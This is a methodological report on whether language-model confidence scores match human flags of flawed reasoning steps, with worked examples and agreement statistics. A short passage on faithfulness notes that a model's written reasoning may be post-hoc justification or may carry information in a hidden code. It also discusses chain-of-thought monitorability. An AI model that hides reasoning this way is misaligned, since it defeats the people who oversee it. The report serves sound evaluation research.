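# Do model confidence scores agree with human judgements of reasoning quality, and what would agreement show?

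## What is being compared when model confidence is set against human judgement?

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. On a hard question, current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and one such text a trace. A confidence score is a number that researchers can attach to the answer, the whole trace or a small part of it to represent how likely that piece is to be right. People can also read the trace and mark where the reasoning goes wrong. Comparing the two means checking whether the scores drop where the readers find fault. If they do, someone checking a long trace could start with its low-scoring parts.

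The parts are called steps, and a step is any unit of the trace that a reader can judge separately, usually a sentence or a single operation. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe the usual rules for dividing a trace, which are to cut at every sentence or at every blank line. But the layout of a trace depends on the model's training data, so the same rule can produce short steps for one model and long steps for another. Some researchers have a second model divide the trace instead. The long traces of recent reasoning models are even harder to divide. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, note that these traces lack clear boundaries and that their steps differ in importance and depend on one another. Outsiders often can't see the raw trace at all. Developers have reasons to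 withhold it, including that competitors could train on it, but Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that at least qualified third parties should have access.

Suppose a model is asked how much a customer pays for 3 notebooks at $4 each and 5 pencils at $2 each, with 10% off the total. It writes five steps and arrives at $20.80, but the right answer is $19.80. The scores and flags below are also invented. Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote in a step. P(true) is the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the step was correct.

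| Step | Token-probability confidence | P(true) | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notebooks: 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.95 | 0.9 | | |
| 2. Pencils: 5 × 2 = 10 | 0.96 | 0.9 | | |
| 3. Total: 12 + 10 = 22 | 0.97 | 0.9 | | |
| 4. Discount: 10% of 12 = 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.9 | flag | flag |
| 5. To pay: 22 − 1.20 = 20.80 | 0.94 | 0.8 | | flag |

The flaw is in step 4, which takes the discount from the notebooks alone. Token-probability confidence is lowest at that step, but P(true) stays at 0.9 and drops only at step 5, which rater B flags and rater A does not. Even in five lines of arithmetic, then, whether the model's confidence agrees with human judgement depends on which score and which rater are compared. A score of 0.90 is also low only relative to the scores around it.

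### Scores read from the model's probabilities

Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest confidence score collects the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the text. Multiplying them would punish length: twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of about 0.36, and forty give 0.13, though the model was equally sure of every token. This is why researchers usually normalise by length, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. One standard form, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) applies to answers, is the geometric mean of the m token probabilities:

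confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) / m]

Both the short text and the long one then score 0.95.

Confidence scores can be computed in many ways, which may rank the same steps differently. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. It averages entropy over the tokens of a step and treats high entropy as low confidence. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives a whole trace one score, averaging over only the least probable tenth of its tokens, on the grounds that most tokens are generic and do little to distinguish strong traces from weak ones.

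Gani and colleagues' method also uses hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes before producing its next token, to work out how each step relates to the one before. It then blends each step's score with a running score, weighted 40% new and 60% old. Applying only the blending to the token-probability column above gives 0.936 at step 4 and 0.938 at step 5. The flawed step still scores lowest, but barely, because its drop now carries over into the next step. This seems to improve agreement with rater B and reduce agreement with rater A.

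These scores all measure how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it. They are not self-reports, which are statements a model makes about its own answer or reasoning. Predictable text can be wrong. A step that repeats a common misconception can have a high probability, as Liu and colleagues point out, while a correct step that takes an unusual approach can have a low one. Calculating the scores also requires access to the probabilities, which closed models may not provide.

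### Asking the model, or reading its tone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(true) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models that are now outdated. They had a model propose an answer, showed it the question again with the proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to (A). Kadavath and colleagues also applied the method to whole written solutions of school mathematics problems, and Liu and colleagues apply it to single steps. Without worked examples in the prompt, the original scores tended to cluster around 50% and matched the actual rate of correct answers poorly, but adding examples improved the match.

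P(true) is close to a self-report, although researchers read the number from the model's probabilities and not from anything it writes. Kadavath and colleagues mention in a footnote that language models typically have no explicit way of telling their own text from text that somebody else supplied. The procedure runs unchanged on a solution written by someone else, so P(true) is the model's judgement of a piece of text, whether or not the model wrote it.

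Verbalised confidence is the confidence level given in a model's output, such as "90%". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes an early version from 2022, in which Lin and colleagues specially trained GPT-3 to append a probability to each answer. Researchers now mostly ask for the confidence level without such training. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 for a score between 0 and 100. They also asked for fair betting odds, which the models interpreted differently from one another, and checked whether a model kept its answer when told to think again.

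That last measure, a kind of behavioural confidence, depended heavily on the prompt. On questions about causal judgement, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers when simply asked to think again carefully, but 98% when the request came after the confidence question and presented double-checking as routine. A figure like "98% confident" is therefore hard to interpret without the wording that produced it.

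A confidence score can combine the number a model states with the probabilities behind it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets each digit from 0 to 9 stand for the midpoint of a tenth of the scale, so that 9 means 0.95, and weights the digits by the probability the model gave them. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, it would most likely write 9, a stated confidence of 0.95, but the weighted score is 0.88.

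In a self-rating of quality, a model judges its own reasoning and not only its answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* shows the model a question and its own response and asks for the probability that the reasoning is correct. The model could also be asked for a grade, such as the one Davies and Bearman recommend for readability, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model assigns after calibration against human ratings. Such a grade is a self-rating only when the grader also wrote the trace. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B graded the readability of traces written by Qwen3-14B, so the grades are a second model's opinion.

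Models also express confidence without anyone asking, through hedging words. "The discount is probably 10% of 12" and "the discount is 10% of 12" make the same claim with different degrees of confidence. To compare that confidence with other scores, researchers have to convert it to a number. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would assign to it from the language alone. In practice, a judge model estimates this probability. Gani and colleagues give their judge rated examples, including a sentence with "probably" at 0.689, one with odds "about even" at 0.506, and "The answer is 100" at 1.0. On short statements, the judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. Every step in the notebook trace, including the flawed one, would score near 1 because none contains a hedge.

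### Scores from repeated attempts

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because the program that runs it usually picks tokens partly at random. An answer's sampling consistency is the share of samples that agree with it. For example, if 14 of 20 attempts at the notebook problem end in $19.80, that answer scores 0.7. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* uses "self-consistency" for this share, measured for the most frequent answer, whereas *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses the same term for the average stated confidence among the samples that reached the most frequent answer.

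A single step is harder to score this way, because a fresh attempt may not contain a matching step. Gani and colleagues therefore hold the question and all earlier steps fixed, sample ten continuations, and have a judge count how many are consistent with the original step. Suppose this is done after step 3 of the notebook trace, and seven continuations take 10% of 22 while three repeat the flawed step by taking 10% of 12. The flawed step then scores 0.3. If the model were prone to this mistake, the step might score 0.9, because the score rises with how often the model repeats a step, even when the step is wrong.

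Consensus scores try to get around this by bringing in the answer key. Liu and colleagues sample 20 traces per problem and keep those that end in the correct answer. In their simpler method, a step's score depends on its resemblance to steps in the correct traces:

score of a step = average, over the correct traces, of its similarity to the steps in that trace

The similarity to each trace can be that of the closest matching step or the mean over all its steps. The paper gives as an example a problem about pencils and notebooks, much like the one above. Two correct solutions both compute the cost of the pencils and the cost of the notebooks, but in different orders, so those steps should score high in any order. A step that computes 10% of 12 would have no good match and should score low.

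Liu and colleagues keep only correct traces because a consensus over all of them cannot distinguish the right method from a common mistake. When they included every trace, the scores were often little better than guessing at separating good steps from bad ones. Without an answer key, they can treat the majority answer as correct, which is about as reliable as the majority answer itself. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) uses a related method that pools all its sampled traces and gives more weight to an answer when many traces share its supporting steps.

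The papers call these numbers confidence, but they are not self-reports. Liu and colleagues say their score measures a step's reliability, not the model's own certainty. A match between consensus scores and human flags is not evidence that models can detect their own errors, because the match depends partly on the answer key.

### What the human is judging

A human flag is a rater's mark that a step is wrong, unsupported or otherwise of low quality. Raters can be judging any of four things when they flag a step.

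One human judgement is whether the answer is right, which a rater can tell only with the answer key or by solving the problem. A right answer doesn't establish that the reasoning is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which right answers with invalid traces were easy to find on hard problems, reaching 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics. Some step labels also measure answer correctness indirectly, because researchers score a step by the chance of reaching the right answer from there. This requires an answer key but no human reader.

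Another is whether a step is sound, meaning that it is true or justified and follows from what precedes it. A competent rater can check this from the question and the written trace. Lee and Hockenmaier divide soundness into groundedness, which is whether a step is true to the question and any evidence supplied with it, and validity, which is whether the inference or calculation is free of error. Step 4 of the notebook trace correctly calculates 10% of 12 as 1.20, but the question applies the discount to the total. Step 5 subtracts correctly using the earlier figures but gets a false result. Rater A flags only the step where the error enters and rater B flags every step with a wrong number, though both have read the trace accurately.

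A rater may instead ask whether the trace is clear and complete, which is also visible in the text. If step 3 were deleted, the 22 in step 5 would appear without explanation, although any reader could work it out. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this as a failure of coherence, not validity, and warn that coherence is more subjective than the other criteria because people differ on which steps are too obvious to need writing. A clear trace can still be unsound. The flawed notebook trace is easy to follow and would score well on Davies and Bearman's readability scale, which deliberately ignores correctness.

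The last is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. (Some authors use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question and earlier steps, which belongs under soundness.) A rater cannot see whether a trace is faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a readable trace may not reflect the model's underlying reasoning, and Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may need to write the tokens to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the wording may carry information in a hidden code.

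Checking for any of these takes an experiment, such as altering the trace to see whether the answer changes, or planting a hint to see whether the model reports using it in the trace. A corrected notebook trace that ends in $19.80 could be sound in every line and still play no part in how the model reached that answer, while the flawed trace could be an exact record of what the model did. Raters A and B would place their flags the same way whether or not the trace showed how the model reached its answer.

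## How is agreement measured, and what counts as good agreement?

The notebook trace has only five steps and two raters, so a reader can see where the scores and the flags coincide. For hundreds of traces, researchers have to summarize the comparison as a number. Raters usually give a yes or no for each step, but confidence scores are graded. Researchers can choose a cut-off and treat every step scoring below it as flagged, or they can keep the graded scores and test whether the steps that raters flagged tend to score lower. Both approaches are complicated by the fact that most steps have nothing wrong with them.

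### When almost every step is fine

Suppose humans flag 10 of 100 steps. The model's scores put 10 steps below the cut-off, and 4 of these are flagged steps. Raw agreement is the share of steps that both sides treat the same way:

raw agreement = (steps both mark + steps neither marks) / all steps

Of 100 steps, the model and the humans both flag 4 and neither flags 84, so raw agreement is 88%. But a model that flags nothing would score 90%, because it agrees with the humans on the 90 steps they didn't flag.

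Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side placed its marks at random. Both would mark a step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. For the model that marks nothing, pₑ equals its raw agreement of 0.90, so kappa is 0.

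Kappa depends partly on how rarely humans flag steps, and readers can't tell from its value alone how large that effect is. Suppose the model still catches 40% of flagged steps and still marks one unflagged step in 15, but humans flag only 1 step in 100. Kappa drops to 0.08, though the model is exactly as good at telling flagged steps from unflagged ones.

A study of human rights cases shows the effect in real data. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students read the model's answers, but not its hidden reasoning, and checked each one for the four steps of the court's legal test, which include whether the interference with expression was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Over 240 items, raw agreement among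 the students was 97%, but kappa (in Fleiss' version, which allows more than two raters) was 0.14.

The published averages imply that only 13 of the 720 individual ratings were "absent". Students who gave that rating at random at the same rate would agree about 96.5% of the time, which leaves little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact of this imbalance. That is a fair defence of the students, who clearly agree that GPT-5.4 nearly always includes every step. But they disagreed on 11 items, and the averages imply that the three students never all called the same step absent. They hardly agree at all on which steps are missing, and a comparison with confidence scores has to answer that kind of question.

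The study also had three other models judge the assessments, and the models matched the students' consensus on 96–98% of items. If consensus means the majority view, a judge that answered "present" every time would have matched it on 238 of the 240 items, or 99%.

Gwet's AC coefficients keep the form of kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no flags, the coefficient AC1 uses

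pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of steps that the two sides mark. When marks are rare, this pₑ is close to 0, while kappa's is close to 1. AC1 for the court ratings would be about 0.97. AC2 extends the idea to graded ratings and gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, two ratings one point apart earn 15/16 of the credit for an exact match.

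Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, chose AC2 because kappa becomes unstable when most ratings are the same. They used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, and two experts with doctorates in tax law rated the results from 1 to 5. The experts gave identical ratings for the form of the model's summaries in 78.6% of 28 cases, which produced an AC2 of 0.98 but a kappa of −0.11.

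The averages in the study fit only one pattern of ratings. One expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different ones, and every other rating was a 5. AC2 is high because both experts rated nearly everything highly. Kappa is slightly negative because they never picked out the same summary as weaker. AC2 suits a study of whether the summaries are good, but it is much less suitable when the goal is to find flaws. In the 100-step example, AC1 is higher for the model that marks nothing (0.89) than for the model that finds four flagged steps (0.85).

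Precision and recall leave out the steps that neither side marks, so a large number of sound steps can't inflate them:

precision = flagged steps the model marks / all steps the model marks

recall = flagged steps the model marks / all flagged steps

Precision and recall are both 0.4 in the example. Neither is enough alone, since a model can get perfect precision by marking one obvious error and perfect recall by marking everything. Recall also depends on whose list counts as the truth. Of the 30 issues that DeepSeek V3 extracted from the 20 judgments both experts read, 28 matched issues on each expert's list, a precision of 93%. But one expert had listed 47 issues and the other 37, so recall was 60% against the first and 76% against the second. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is the same whichever list counts as the truth.

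The table below adds a model that marks 30 steps, including 9 of the 10 flagged ones. In the last three rows, a mark counts as a low score. The next part explains the measures used in those rows.

| Measure | Marks 10 steps, 4 flagged | Marks nothing | Marks 30 steps, 9 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
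| Precision | 0.40 | undefined | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Precision-recall area, flagged steps positive | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Precision-recall area, sound steps positive | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The model that marks 30 steps has the lowest raw agreement and AC1, and its kappa is about the same as that of the model that marks 10. Someone who must not miss an error would probably prefer it despite its 21 false alarms, but someone with time to check only ten steps would not.

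### Measures that need no cut-off

AUROC compares every sound step with every flagged step, where "sound" simply means that the rater did not flag it:

AUROC = (pairs in which the sound step scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

In the notebook trace, token-probability confidence has an AUROC of 1 against either rater, because the flagged steps always score lowest. P(true) drops only at step 5. Against rater A, who flagged only step 4, the flagged step ties with three sound steps and scores above step 5, so P(true) has an AUROC of 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, worse than guessing. Against rater B, who also flagged step 5, its AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

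AUROC doesn't depend on how rare flags are, which makes it easier to compare across datasets. But it doesn't show how many sound steps a reader would have to check to find the flagged ones. Say a dataset has 1,000 sound steps and 10 flagged ones, and every flagged step scores below 950 of the sound steps and above the other 50. AUROC is 0.95, yet a reader who starts from the lowest score checks 50 sound steps before reaching the first flagged one.

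The area under the precision-recall curve does reflect that work. One common version, average precision, lowers the strictness of the cut-off step by step and adds up

(R₁ − R₀)P₁ + (R₂ − R₁)P₂ + …

where P and R are precision and recall at each cut-off and R₀ is 0. The result depends heavily on which class counts as positive, meaning which class the measure treats as the thing to find. Guessing earns roughly the share of positive steps. With 10% of steps flagged, that is 0.10 if flagged steps are positive and 0.90 if sound steps are.

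Liu and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve for their step scores, using step labels from GPT-4o rather than humans, but they do not state which class is positive. On competition mathematics with the model Phi-4-reasoning, P(true) had an area of 0.74 even though its AUROC was 0.53, which is close to guessing. Their accuracy figures suggest that about three quarters of those steps were correct, so correct steps were probably the positive class. If so, guessing would also give an area of about 0.75.

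When humans give graded ratings and not flags, researchers can use a rank correlation. Spearman's version, for n items without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the human rights study, the three judge models' ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was correlated at 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. These are second opinions on GPT-5.4's reasoning, not self-reports.

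A rank correlation does not show whether one rater gives higher scores than another overall. On conciseness, DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the assessments 0.44 points higher on average than the students did, while GPT-5.5's average rating was almost exactly the same as theirs. DeepSeek's correlation with the students was still slightly higher, at 0.28 against 0.23. Correlations also tend to be low when ratings bunch together, as the students' did around 4 and 5, because small differences of opinion then change the ranking.

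Raina and colleagues also found almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between the students' comprehensiveness ratings and whether GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's ruling. This is a reason not to use answer correctness in place of human ratings of reasoning. The predictions were a weak test, though, because they were right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, and always predicting a violation would have been right in 77%.

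Another measure asks only about the step a reader would check first:

match rate = traces whose lowest-scoring step is flagged / all traces with a flag

If one step in a trace of n steps is flagged, a random guess has a 1 in n chance of matching it. A match rate of 60% is therefore only slightly better than chance for two-step traces (50%) but six times chance for ten-step traces (10%). When traces differ in length, the chance rate is the average of 1/n across traces, not 1 divided by the average length. For one two-step trace and one ten-step trace, the chance rate is (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.30, whereas using their average length of six would give 0.17. Liu and colleagues report match rates of 60% and 80% for two models without giving a chance rate. The measure also ignores near misses and any flagged steps beyond the first one found.

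### Why calibration and discrimination can come apart

Calibration is about the level of the scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts steps into bins by confidence, usually of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its steps that are right:

ECE = Σ (steps in bin / all steps) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The best possible ECE is 0. Giving all 100 steps in the example a score of 0.90 achieves this, because 90% of them are unflagged, but the AUROC is 0.5, so the scores don't help find the flaws. If every sound step instead scores 0.25 and every flagged step 0.15, the AUROC is 1, a perfect ranking, but the ECE is 0.69 because the scores are far too low for the sound steps. Researchers could correct this by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't make a constant score distinguish sound steps from flagged ones.

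Liu and colleagues found a similar case when they compared nine step scores for a DeepSeek model on school mathematics problems, again using GPT-4o's labels. Length-normalised token probability had the lowest ECE, 0.12, but its AUROC was 0.37, meaning it tended to rank wrong steps above right ones. A researcher going by ECE alone would have picked this score.

A low ECE can also come mostly from the sound steps, because there are so many of them. *ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025) tested how well models judge the steps of other models' solutions to science problems. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an ECE of 1.9% overall but 76.9% on incorrect steps. The constant score of 0.90 would show the same pattern, with an ECE of 0 overall and 0.90 on flagged steps, so this gap can't show on its own how well GPT-4o told correct steps from incorrect ones. The average probability it gave to a step being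 correct measures this more directly, and was 14 to 48 percentage points lower for incorrect steps than for correct ones, depending on the type of error.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which part of a trace to read first, but calibration matters for deciding whether a trace needs checking at all.

### Steps from one trace are not independent

A wrong figure in one step often makes the next step wrong too, as in the notebook trace. Scores can carry over as well, and a strict rater may flag several steps for the same fault. A hundred steps therefore contain less information than a hundred unrelated observations. If every trace has m steps and r is the correlation between steps of the same trace, a standard approximation is

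effective number of steps = all steps / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If ten traces have ten steps each, and steps in the same trace have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 steps provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 100 as independent is too narrow.

A cluster bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole traces. Researchers draw traces at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, then recompute the measure from all the steps in them. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Piccioli and colleagues resampled court judgments this way 10,000 times. Of the 72 legal citations that DeepSeek V3 extracted, 72% were relevant according to one expert's list, with an interval from 54% to 90%. Treating the citations as independent would give an interval of roughly 62% to 83%, a little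 over half as wide.

Sometimes even the trace is too small a unit to treat as independent, because attempts at the same question tend to share mistakes. Liu and colleagues averaged their main results over 10,000 traces per dataset, which would cover only 500 questions if they used all 20 samples for each. Similarly, the 240 items in the human rights study come from 22 court cases.

Pooling steps from different traces can also change what is being measured. Suppose an easy trace has ten sound steps, all scoring 0.9, and a hard one has five sound and five flagged steps, all scoring 0.5. Pooled AUROC is 0.83 because the easy trace's steps outscore every flagged step. Within the hard trace, AUROC is 0.5, so the scores can show which trace needs checking but not which steps. Pooling can also change the reported recall. Measured against one expert's issue lists for 35 judgments, DeepSeek V3's recall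 was 70% with all issues pooled. It was 86% when Piccioli and colleagues calculated recall for each judgment and then averaged the results, because a few difficult judgments accounted for many of the misses.

### What counts as good agreement

No fixed threshold works for all of these measures. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair". That would include the 0.33 in the example, but the same ability to detect flaws gave 0.08 when flags were rarer. A better comparison is with the result of a trivial strategy on the same steps, such as marking nothing, giving every step the same confidence or picking a step at random. If a confidence score doesn't clearly beat these, with an interval computed over traces, there isn't good evidence that it can find flaws.

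Disagreement between human raters limits how well any score can match them, so their agreement with each other gives an idea of what is achievable. The two tax experts reached an F1 of 88% with each other on legal issues and 97% on citations. DeepSeek V3 reached 73% to 84% with the experts on issues and 74% to 75% on citations.

A model's inconsistency between runs also limits how well it can agree with people. When Piccioli and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 a second time with identical settings, the two runs agreed at 78% on issues and 73% on citations. Invented citations probably lowered the second figure, which was calculated before a filter removed them. Even so, much of the gap between model and experts may be random variation between runs. A confidence score that changes from run to run will also fall short of perfect agreement with any fixed set of flags.

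Models that agree with one another may still disagree with humans. In the human rights study, the three judge models agreed with one another more than the students did when rating comprehensiveness. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students. But no model's ratings correlated above 0.33 with the students' average.

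## How reliable are the human flags?

Two raters who read the same trace may flag different steps, and a confidence score that matches one rater's flags will then differ from the other's. How often this happens depends on the instructions, the traces and the raters. In the studies below, chance-corrected agreement between humans ranges from about 0 to 0.7.

### What a step label records

One large source of human flags is PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The labellers read solutions to competition mathematics problems that a version of GPT-4 had written, one step per line. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example if it was valid but a poor suggestion. Anyone who compares these labels with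 confidence scores has to decide whether a neutral step counts as flagged.

PRM800K's labels stop at the first incorrect step in each solution. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their best reward model, trained to predict the step labels, had rated highly. They chose these because they expected to learn little from obvious mistakes. The flaws in PRM800K are therefore unusually convincing, at least to a model, and may be harder to detect with a confidence score than ordinary flaws.

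In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions, annotators identified the first wrong step, if there was one. Annotators in *AutoPRM* (2024) also looked for the first significant error, but every later step was also labelled "incorrect". The two raters of the notebook trace differed in the same way, since only rater B flagged the step that inherited the error.

Human flags depend on whether raters mark only the step where an error enters or every later step as well, and the difference grows with the length of the trace. If an error enters at step 4 of ten, the first rule produces one flag and the second produces seven. Raw agreement is then 40% and kappa is 0.09, although both raters found the same error.

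Labelling rules also differ on steps that are true but unexplained. Under the ProcessBench rule, such a step is wrong only if the gap undermines the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to flag the first unjustified step, using labels that come partly from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of times the model flagged a step before the one marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect that the labelling rule explains most of the mismatch, but they haven't tested this, and some of the early flags may be false alarms. Labels from a proof checker can also be wrong. In one example, a sound step was labelled "incorrect" because its Lean translation named a theorem in a form that the software didn't accept.

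Finding flaws in specialised subjects requires experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its specific errors. For some datasets, researchers prompted models to insert the flaws, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote the results. When researchers know where a flaw is, they can count how often raters miss it. Agreement between raters doesn't measure this, because two people can overlook the same flaw.

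People overlook many flaws. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which evaluators found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model, which means they missed at least a third of the flaws without that help. The experiment used summaries rather than reasoning traces, but a trace gives a reader at least as much to check.

### Agreement depends on the question

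Each ProcessBench label rests on three annotators who agreed, out of at most five. The table shows how often the first three were enough.

| ProcessBench problems | First three agree, flawed solutions | First three agree, sound solutions | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest set | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| Second set | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| Third set | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
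| Hardest set | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Annotators agree less often on flawed solutions, partly because they have to name the same step, whereas on a sound solution they only have to find nothing wrong. In the hardest set, 27% of the flawed solutions needed a fifth annotator. The dataset excludes solutions on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed, so the labels look more certain than the judgements behind them.

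In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), native speakers of eleven languages read 179 model solutions to grade-school word problems. They judged whether each final answer was right and, if it wasn't, made the harder judgement of whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same solutions. It agreed with the human raters on correctness at a kappa of 0.93, but on the dropped or misused detail at only 0.09.

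A kappa this low might mean that nobody can apply the category consistently. To test this, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language judge the 142 wrong solutions again. On the 121 that got a definite verdict both times, the two humans agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither had a kappa above 0.094 with the inspector. The published percentages imply that at least one human saw a dropped detail in 60 solutions and that both did in 40.

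Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the exact instructions that the humans had received. On the 106 solutions where it gave a definite verdict, its agreement with the second group of humans rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the original gap therefore came from the prompt, which had a broader definition and instructions to look for several kinds of failure in every solution. A low kappa between a model and one set of human flags could result from a poor judge, a poor prompt or an unusable category. Beesetty needed the second group of humans to show that the category was usable, and the rerun to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

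The 0.659 slightly overstates the agreement. It leaves out 21 solutions that the second group marked as unclear, and counting those as "yes" lowers it to 0.467. Both groups had also seen the same worked example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category. The solutions came from only eight problems, with the numbers and languages changed.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, report a similar level of agreement, but with a more forgiving statistic. Eight graduate students reviewed 70 pieces of deliberately flawed reasoning and decided whether each was good enough to use in a test, which required, for example, a flaw subtle enough to mislead a non-expert. Two students read each item and agreed 85.5% of the time. The paper converts this to a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.71, which sets chance agreement at 50% however often the raters say yes:

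2 × 0.855 − 1 = 0.71

The students accepted most items, so ordinary kappa was probably lower. If each of them accepted 90%, it would be 0.19.

In a separate check, Han and colleagues compared labels from OpenAI's model o3 with human labels on a narrower question, whether a model's output had explicitly pointed out the reasoning flaw the researchers had planted. o3's labels matched the human labels 93.8% of the time, probably in large part because the answer is visible in the text.

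Raters seem to find it harder to judge whether a step is useful than whether it is correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search for documents before they answer, and uses step labels from the model QwQ-32B. A frontier model agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.82 on answer steps and 0.52 on search steps, but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps, where the question was whether a step added "new useful information". Both raters were models, and reasoning steps made up just 10% of the audit. The research team also labelled 50 traces by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps, but that figure pools all kinds of step, so it could hide low agreement on reasoning steps.

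### Can people recognise reasoning that ignores the evidence?

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) reports the lowest agreement of all. In the study, copies of a model debated whether a claim was true, and raters judged how faithful the written reasoning was to the evidence supplied. That is closer to what this report calls soundness than to what it calls faithfulness, because the raters were comparing one text with another.

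Ten people rated 30 items in Korean and three people rated 200 items in English, with two people in both groups. On a five-point scale, Fleiss' kappa was at most 0.018. The three English-language raters gave the same rating to only 9 of their 200 items. They agreed more on a yes-or-no flag for unsupported claims, where kappa between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. In the Korean-language group, one rater flagged every item and another flagged 5%, which suggests that they understood the task differently.

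Shin also treats the raters as inconsistent with themselves, because the two people in both groups changed their average rating by 0.8 and 1.4 points. These two had been the harshest and the most lenient raters in the Korean-language group, and the published averages imply that both moved towards the middle. But the English items were different claims from a different dataset, so the change could easily be a reasonable response to them.

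In the paper's most striking result, humans recognised 0 of 15 cases of unfaithful debate reasoning, while six language models recognised an average of 6. This is very weak evidence, because Shin picked the 15 items on the basis of a theorem in the paper that predicts unfaithfulness there. The theorem implies that when a debate receives no new evidence after the start, the debaters' text can't, on average, gain information about the evidence from one round to the next. It doesn't establish that any particular piece of reasoning is unsupported.

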